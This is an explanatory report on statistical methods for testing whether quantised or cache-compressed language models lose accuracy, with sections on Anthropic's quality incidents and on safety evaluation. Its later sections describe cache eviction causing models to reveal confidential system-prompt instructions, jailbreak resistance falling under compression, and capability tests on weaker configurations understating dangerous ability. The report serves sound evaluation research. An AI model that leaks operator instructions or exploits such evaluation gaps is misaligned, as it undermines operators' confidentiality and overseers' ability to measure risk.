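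Two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B answered the same 25,282 questions as the original. The first used 8-bit numbers for the parameters, and 8.7% of the answers changed, with about as many becoming right as becoming wrong. The second used them for the cache and the attention calculation, and 9.0% changed, but about 1,240 answers became wrong and only about 1,040 became right. If both directions were equally likely, an imbalance that large would occur about once in 60,000 such tests. So the two versions changed nearly the same share of answers, but the first showed no detectable loss and the second had a real loss of 0.8 percentage points in accuracy.

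Pairing made this small loss detectable. The 0.8-point gap is about four standard errors when the tester compares answers question by question, but fewer than two when the tester treats the scores as coming from separate samples. These questions used mostly short texts, so the result doesn't measure how much an 8-bit cache affects long ones.

### Reporting the worst task

A pooled comparison can miss a loss that affects only one task. Kübler and colleagues found an example in a third version of Llama-3.1-8B, with 8-bit parameters and 16-bit calculations. Its overall accuracy fell by 0.11 points, and the pooled test found no significant loss (p = 0.21), but a test of the worst task alone gave p = 0.014.

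The worst task needs its own statistical test because one of many tasks will often look bad by chance. With 13 independent tasks and no loss on any of them, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" drop at the 5% level is about 49%. Kübler and colleagues correct for this by simulation. They keep the number of changed answers on each task, toss a fair coin to decide whether each change is a gain or a loss, and record the largest drop across tasks relative to its standard error. Repeating this many times shows how large the worst drop tends to be when there is no loss.

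A developer should therefore publish the score for every task, name the worst, and state how many tasks the comparison included. The mean is still useful for detecting a small loss spread across all the tasks.

### Ruling out a loss instead of failing to find one

A test with few questions will usually find no significant difference even if the loss is large, yet many papers use such a result to support a claim of no loss. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) calculates the smallest difference a paired test can reliably detect if 10% of the answers change. That difference is about 8.9 points with 100 questions and 4.0 with 500. A 100-question test would therefore often miss a five-point loss.

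A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim of no loss. Before collecting data, the tester fixes the largest acceptable loss, d. The tester can then claim no loss only if the data rule out a loss of d or more.

The number of questions follows from a short calculation. Count each answer that becomes wrong as +1, each that becomes right as −1 and each unchanged one as 0. The average is the loss in accuracy. If there is no true loss and a share s of the answers change, the standard error of that average is √(s/n) for n questions. A one-sided 5% test requires the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors to stay below d. To have an 80% chance of passing, the tester must allow another 0.842 standard errors for bad luck. Setting the sum equal to d gives

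(1.645 + 0.842) × √(s/n) = d, so n ≈ 6.2 × s/d²

If 10% of answers change and d is 2 points, the test needs 0.62/0.0004, or about 1,550 questions. Halving d to 1 point quadruples that to about 6,200. The test also needs about 6,200 questions if d stays at 2 points but the model's true loss is 1 point, because the true loss is then only 1 point below the limit.

Singh uses this formula to recommend sample sizes. In the median published comparison, 12% of answers changed, so a margin of 2 points requires about 1,850 questions. Singh's figures are right for a test that only has to rule out a loss, but Singh presents them as requirements for an equivalence test, which must rule out a large gain as well as a large loss. At these sample sizes, an equivalence test would have about a 60% chance of passing, not 80%. Replacing 6.2 with 8.6 in the formula raises the chance to 80%.

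The formula requires few questions for a needle test because few answers change on an easy task. If 1% of answers change, about 155 questions are enough to rule out a 2-point loss. But when scores are this close to the ceiling, a model can lose less than 2 points, pass a rigorous non-inferiority test, and still perform far worse on harder tasks.

The margin therefore has to suit the task. On a task with a baseline of 75%, a 2-point loss is about 0.1 units of ability. The same loss of ability would lower a needle score of 99.5% by only about 0.05 points. Ruling out a drop that small would take roughly 100,000 questions, even if only 0.5% of the needle answers changed. The harder task would need far fewer questions.

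*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) is a rare study with a stated margin. It compares a 4-bit format with the best-scoring version of each model on 542 programming tasks and allows a loss of 3 points. After correction for testing several model sizes, the 3-billion-parameter model passed (p < 0.001), while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models narrowly failed (p = 0.051 for both). By the formula, 542 tasks are enough for this margin only if no more than about 8% of the answers change.

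### What published sample sizes can rule out

Studies of long input tend to use far fewer than 1,550 questions. *S⁴R* (2026), which proposes a compressed cache, uses 20 examples for each of seven RULER tasks at 128,000 tokens. *RBS-Attention* (2026), on sparse attention, uses 503 questions from the LongBench v2 benchmark for its main results and 130 RULER examples to examine how its method selects text. The table applies the formula in reverse to these and other studies, assuming that 10% of answers change and that there is no true loss.

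| Test | Questions | Smallest loss it could reliably rule out |
|---|---|---|
| S⁴R, one RULER task | 20 | 17.6 points |
| Kobayashi and colleagues or Oskin, one RULER task at one length | 100 | 7.9 points |
| RBS-Attention, examination of its selection method | 130 | 6.9 points |
| LongBench v2 | 503 | 3.5 points |
| Kübler and colleagues, all short benchmarks together | 25,282 | 0.5 points |

These limits would be tighter for a method that changed fewer answers. They also apply to results on a single task, and several of these studies combine many tasks. Pooling tasks gives a larger sample, but the average can then hide a loss on one of them.

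Oskin gives a 95% interval for each needle score and treats differences inside the intervals as parity. This is a sensible precaution against announcing gains that are only luck, but it is too generous to the method when the difference is a loss. On a test with three similar needles, for instance, Mistral-7B found 88 of 100 with the method and 93 with full attention. These results are consistent with no loss, but also with a loss of more than ten points.

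The shortage of questions seems to be less severe outside long-context research. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. Of the 11 that gave enough information, ten used enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula. But none of the 16 fixed a margin in advance or released individual answers, so nobody else could check which answers had changed.

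### The case of Minima-KV

Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026) are unusually open about the limits of their evidence in *Minima-KV*. Their method keeps every entry in the KV cache, but stores recent and important parts with 8 bits per number and older parts with about 3. They tested it on Qwen3.6-27B with RULER's eight needle tasks, using 32 examples of each, and with LongBench v2.

At 16,000 tokens, the full and compressed caches both found every needle. At 4,000 tokens, the full cache got the equivalent of 249 out of 256 right, and the compressed cache 240. The paper reports this difference as 0.9 points, but these counts give 3.5. Nearly all of the loss came from retrieval among decoys with code labels, where the score fell from 81% to 56%. This was also the task on which the full cache scored lowest. It is unclear why the full cache did worse on it at 4,000 tokens than at 16,000.

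On LongBench v2, with texts cut to 16,000 tokens, the full cache answered 190 of the 503 questions correctly and the compressed cache answered 186. Five answers became wrong and one became right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the six would be losses about 11% of the time, so the loss is not statistically significant. The non-inferiority calculation is more informative because it puts an upper limit on the loss, at about 1.6 points, although six changed answers are too few for that limit to be precise. No margin was set, but the result would have met a 2-point margin and missed a 1-point margin.

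Even a 2-point margin would be weak evidence here. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the baseline scored only 38%. Most of its correct answers may have been guesses, which a damaged cache would hardly affect.

Kozyrev and Maiboroda note that they have no confidence intervals for the paired differences, did not fix a margin in advance, and tested only one model on one type of processor. They also warn that their quality scores and speed measurements come from different configurations. A faster setting can behave differently from the one that passed the tests, so developers should test the configuration that users will get.

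### Is this too expensive?

A proper test of long input can take a lot of computing time. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how long Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, takes to read a text with full attention on one Nvidia H200 processor. At 128,000 tokens it takes about four seconds, so reading 1,550 texts for a single task would take under two hours. At a million tokens it takes 144 seconds, so the same number would take about 62 hours.

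Generating an answer can take even longer than reading the input. On MRCR, the same researchers let the model use up to 32,768 tokens for its reasoning. With 512,000 tokens of input, a full-length answer would take nearly five minutes to generate, compared with about 41 seconds to read the input. Processing several requests at once would reduce the average time per request, but larger models would increase it. Testing only small models to save time isn't safe, because the weakness in MiniMax's hybrid appeared only at a larger scale.

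The simplest way to reduce the number of questions needed is pairing, which means giving both models the same questions. With a baseline of 75% and 10% of answers changing, a paired test needs 1,550 questions, while a test with separate samples would need about 5,800 per model. Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing questions whose results never change. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times with some randomness on a large exam benchmark and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed nearly half the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the answers that changed under two kinds of quantisation.

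This shortcut needs care with long texts. Random variation in the output imitates rounding errors reasonably well, but not the deletion of a passage. A model that always answers a question correctly with its full cache may get it wrong every time once an eviction method has deleted the relevant sentence, and the trimmed test would no longer include that question. The margin also has to change, because the questions lost in a 2-point drop on the full benchmark make up a larger percentage of a shorter one.

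A small test is still worth running first to catch gross faults. If a fault makes the model miss one needle in ten, a test with 30 independent needles has a 96% chance of revealing it. In Oskin's results, Mistral-7B with full attention found none of 100 needles at four times its training length, an extreme failure that far fewer than 1,550 questions would reveal.

Kozyrev and Maiboroda also caught a serious fault this way. They tried a faster form of arithmetic in their software and ran only 16 examples of each needle task at 16,000 tokens. Scores on three tasks with several needles fell to between 78% and 88%, enough to show that the setting was unsafe, while every single-needle task stayed at 100%. Even a quick check should therefore include some multi-needle questions, which take about as much compute to run as single-needle ones.

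## Why does this matter for claims about capability and safety?

Developers use needle scores as evidence for broader claims, such as that a long context window is useful or that a cheaper version of a model works well. The same reasoning can affect safety, because a model may have to follow an instruction it read many thousands of tokens earlier, and because safety tests also have ceilings.

### Advertised context windows

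An advertised context window is the maximum input a model accepts. A near-perfect needle score shows that the model can also find and copy text from any position in that window, but it doesn't show that the model can compare, count or connect facts across a million tokens.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier work on this gap. The original RULER study tested 17 models with advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens. Almost all found a single needle flawlessly, but only half performed satisfactorily on the full set of tasks at 32,000 tokens. That share depends on the researchers' threshold for "satisfactory", and those models are now old. But the newer models in the ATLAS benchmark also performed worse when the maximum length rose from 128,000 tokens to a million.

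A more informative claim would name a task, an accuracy and the length up to which the model maintains that accuracy. Kutomanov measured something similar for instructions by giving GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. A program checked every replacement, so 2,958 requests yielded 642,430 right-or-wrong trials. The model got 95% of the replacements right with about 37 or 38 rules, but could maintain that accuracy with only 18 or 19 when the rules applied to every word in the text.

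The second result shows that usable length depends on the task, so one number wouldn't be enough for a context window either. A developer would have to publish several figures, such as one for finding a fact, one for combining three facts and one for counting. A needle score could fairly serve as the figure for finding a fact.

### "The same model, cheaper to run"

This claim can mean that the model's parameters haven't changed, or that users get answers as good as before. Two incidents at Anthropic show how much these meanings can differ.

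In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), describes two bugs. One affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and the other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. The company eventually found three bugs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one of them sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

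Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary, indicates that both benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the degradation. A test that scores only the final result gives full marks to a model that makes an error and then corrects it, but the user has to wait longer, and the model might not recover on a harder task.

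Intermittent faults are also hard to detect because unaffected requests dilute their effect on average accuracy. If a fault lowers accuracy from 75% to 65% on 16% of requests, the average drops by only 1.6 points. If a tester asks 500 questions before the fault and another 500 during it, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the test would probably miss the drop. A test run only on servers without the fault would not detect it at all.

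These faults were bugs, not deliberate savings. Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Developers can test a deliberate saving before release because they know what they are changing, but they also need monitoring after release to find bugs in places nobody thought to test. A customer who notices worse answers usually can't tell whether a bug or a deliberate saving caused them.

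The 2026 incident involved both. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code, and two related products to three changes. The company's developer API was unaffected.

| Change | Purpose | Problem | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | March 4 to April 7 |
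| Deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster and cheaper resumption | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn | March 26 to April 10 |
| An instruction to keep answers short | Less wordy output | Coding quality fell | April 16 to April 20 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which the company considered a good tradeoff. Many users disagreed, so Anthropic had misjudged how much the loss mattered to them.

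Deleting old reasoning was also meant to save resources, but a bug made it far more damaging than intended. The model kept working with a shrinking record of why it had made its earlier choices. This resembles KV cache eviction, except that the software removed text from the conversation. Code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle. A needle test in a fresh session would not have triggered it.

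The instruction about length is the clearest example of tests that weren't sensitive enough. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or say how many questions it has, so the drop is hard to judge, but the company found it convincing enough to withdraw the instruction immediately.

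InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the software from its customers. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public build, run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the prompt, and release risky changes gradually. InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who found a shift in Claude's behaviour after analysing 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, far more data than most customers have to support a complaint.

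The company that runs an open model is often not the one that trained it. A host can quantise the model or trim its cache and still offer it under its original name, so the developer's published scores may not apply. Customers can check by sending the same questions to the host and to a reference version. A needle test is a reasonable start because it can reveal major faults such as cut-off input, but a near-perfect score applies only to the configuration in use on the day of the test.

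### Instructions lost from a compressed prompt

Many applications begin every conversation with a system prompt, in which the operator tells the model how to behave and what to keep confidential. Developers have a reason to compress the prompt's cached entries because every conversation reuses them. The question in a needle test directs the model to the hidden sentence, but a rule in a system prompt has to affect the answer even when the user never mentions it.

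*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The methods were StreamingLLM, SnapKV, H2O, TOVA (which deletes the entries that receive the least attention) and K-Norm (which ranks entries by the size of their keys). The tests used 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required word.

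Some instructions failed much sooner than others. When prompts contained several instructions, Llama almost always obeyed the ones about which language to use under light StreamingLLM compression, but its performance on them fell quickly as compression increased. Performance also fell earlier on prompts with several instructions than on prompts with one, so the difficulty of each instruction can't be the only cause of the failures. In the experiments, eviction methods often deleted more of one instruction than of another.

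They then built system prompts that contained a rule not to reveal the instructions and a task. They compressed only the system prompt and measured how well the model did the task and how much of the task description it disclosed when a user asked for it. With the confidentiality rule first, most methods did the task well even under heavy compression, but the model soon began to disclose its instructions. A developer who tested only the task could have concluded that compression did almost no harm.

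Under the heaviest compression, the model disclosed less again because it had lost the text it was supposed to protect. A lower leakage score therefore does not always indicate safer behaviour.

The order of the rule and the task description had a large effect. With the rule first, StreamingLLM and SnapKV kept a much larger share of the task description than of the rule. When the task came first, performance on the task fell quickly instead, though the pattern did not reverse exactly. K-Norm deleted nearly equal shares of both parts but still did badly, because it chose the wrong entries to delete within each.

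The researchers tried two repairs, neither of which increased the size of the cache. In the first, they protected the words that told the model not to disclose its instructions and how to reply instead. In the second, they made each method keep an equal share of both parts:

entries kept from the rule / length of the rule = entries kept from the task / length of the task

For example, if the rule has 60 tokens, the task has 140, and the cache has room for 100, the method keeps 30 tokens from the rule and 70 from the task. The table shows the average of the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage, in points, when the methods deleted 40% to 70% of the entries.

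| Method | Llama, protected words | Llama, equal shares | Qwen, protected words | Qwen, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 19.6 | 22.0 | 16.9 | 18.3 |
| SnapKV | 5.1 | 4.7 | 12.4 | 4.8 |
| TOVA | 2.8 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| H2O | 2.0 | 0.6 | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| K-Norm | 0.1 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.4 |

All 20 results are positive, but five are smaller than their reported margins. The repairs helped StreamingLLM most, which makes sense because it had one of the strongest biases towards the later instruction. Both repairs require someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends, and the first also requires choosing the essential words.

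The prompts in this experiment were short. Once a method deleted more than 70% of the entries, the remaining space was too small to hold even the protected words. The results therefore show that eviction can remove one instruction while keeping another, but they don't measure how often this happens when 100,000 tokens of documents come after a rule.

Models also get worse at following instructions in long conversations without any compression. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which the share of requirements that models met fell from 81% on the first turn to 64% on the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22 points on average, so some of the failures came from not finding instructions that the models could follow. Repetition might also help when a method compresses the cache. Testers need results for the full cache in the same long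 conversations, or they will blame compression for losses that were already there.

Other instructions can be more fragile than safety rules. In Mittal's 2026 experiments, which Kutomanov also reviews, models had to meet requirements about the form of an answer while working on a second task. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with requirements about the end of the answer fell by up to 50%.

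### Safety scores under compression

KVFundaBench, the benchmark that showed large losses in long arithmetic, also tests models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table gives the safety scores Liu and colleagues report for five eviction methods. With the full cache, the score was 89.0%.

| Share of the cache kept | StreamingLLM | H2O | SnapKV | PyramidKV | ChunkKV |
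|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 65.0% | 71.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 88.0% |

With 40% of the cache, three methods matched the full cache almost exactly. With 10%, StreamingLLM lost 36 points on safety but only 0.9 points (from 68.8% to 67.9%) on MMLU's exam questions, which depend less on the prompt.

Liu and colleagues label the safety metric "attack success rate", which would make a lower score better, but they treat every drop in the score as damage. The score is probably the share of attacks that the model resisted. If the label is correct, compression instead made the attacks less successful, which might happen if a method deleted part of the harmful request itself. Readers would need to check how the researchers scored the answers before relying on these figures.

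### Refusal tests near the ceiling

A refusal test measures how often a model declines harmful requests. The goal is a score near 100%, so developers can hardly avoid the ceiling effect. As on any easy task, losing one unit of ability would lower a score of 99.5% only to about 98.7%, but the failure rate would rise from 0.5% to about 1.35%. Across a million harmful requests, the model would fail about 13,500 times instead of 5,000. A test with 300 requests per model version would usually miss the difference.

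The loss is easier to see if the tester allows repeated attempts, as a persistent attacker would make. If each attempt fails or succeeds independently and the model gives a harmful answer with probability f, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 50 attempts per request, this chance is 22% before the loss and 49% after it. A tester could detect that gap with 100 different requests. This means fewer requests to write, but the test still needs 5,000 answers per version, so it doesn't reduce computing time. Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. For example, a model may refuse one request every time and answer another half the time, in which case repeating the first request would reveal nothing new.

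A refusal test can also miss a loss if all its requests are short, because a method that compresses only long inputs would have little or nothing to delete. To check for this, developers would have to place the same requests late in long conversations and compare the results with those from the full cache.

Losing capacity can raise a model's refusal score. A model that can no longer follow a long request may decline it or give a useless answer, and some scoring rules would count both as safe. Testers can check for this by including harmless requests of similar length and difficulty. If the model starts to fail those too, a higher refusal score is poor evidence of greater safety.

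### Testing a weaker version than people can use

Some safety tests measure whether a model can help with a seriously harmful task. A low score on these tests is reassuring, so any capacity loss in the tested version makes the model look safer than it is.

Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards once a model scores 50% on such a test, and the full model would score 60%. To save money, the developer tests a version with a 3-bit cache. If the smaller cache lowers ability by about 0.6 units, as it did in the Red Hat experiment, the score falls to 45%, below the threshold. A needle test would barely detect such a loss, so a high needle score wouldn't justify testing the compressed version in place of the full model.

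Reasoning effort creates a similar gap without any change to the cache. Anthropic says that longer thinking generally improves a model's output, and Claude Code users can choose the effort level. A capability test at medium effort may therefore understate what the same model can do at high effort.

For this reason, dangerous-capability tests should use the strongest configuration that anyone can obtain. If the parameters are public, that includes the full cache at full precision, even if the developer's own service uses a reduced cache. Refusal and instruction-following tests should instead cover every configuration that users receive, including the cheapest to run, because any of them may cause the model to lose a rule it was given. One set of results can serve both purposes only if everyone gets the same configuration.

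The ceiling effect is less dangerous in capability tests than in refusal tests, because a score near 100% on a test of harmful skills already gives the developer reason to take precautions. The ceiling can still hide how much more capable the next model is, so a developer will need harder tasks to tell the two apart.

### When a hidden loss costs nothing

Many people use long context windows only to look things up. Someone who wants the notice period in a contract needs to find one clause, and has no reason to pay for a model's ability to count items across a thousand pages. If a cheaper version of the model finds the clause just as reliably, that person benefits from the lower price and isn't affected by an undetected loss in the model's other abilities.

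This argument holds when the user's searches resemble the ones in the test, meaning that the answer is in one place, the question shares some of its wording, and the document doesn't contain several similar passages. It also depends on how the service manages its cache, because methods like SnapKV can fail on a second question about the same document. Users are better protected if they can check the answer against the clause in the contract.

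The argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose service, because the provider doesn't know what each customer will ask. The same person may look up a clause and later ask for every inconsistency between two contracts. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, most users kept the new default, but those who complained wanted higher effort by default, with the option to lower it for simple tasks. If a provider labels the cheaper configuration and lets customers choose, it doesn't have to guess which abilities they can do without.

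Even a user who only needs retrieval may depend on instructions that someone else wrote. For example, a customer who asks a company's chatbot for a delivery date needs one fact from a long record, but the company also needs the model to keep other customers' details private. If compression removes the privacy rule but keeps the delivery date, the customer won't notice a problem.
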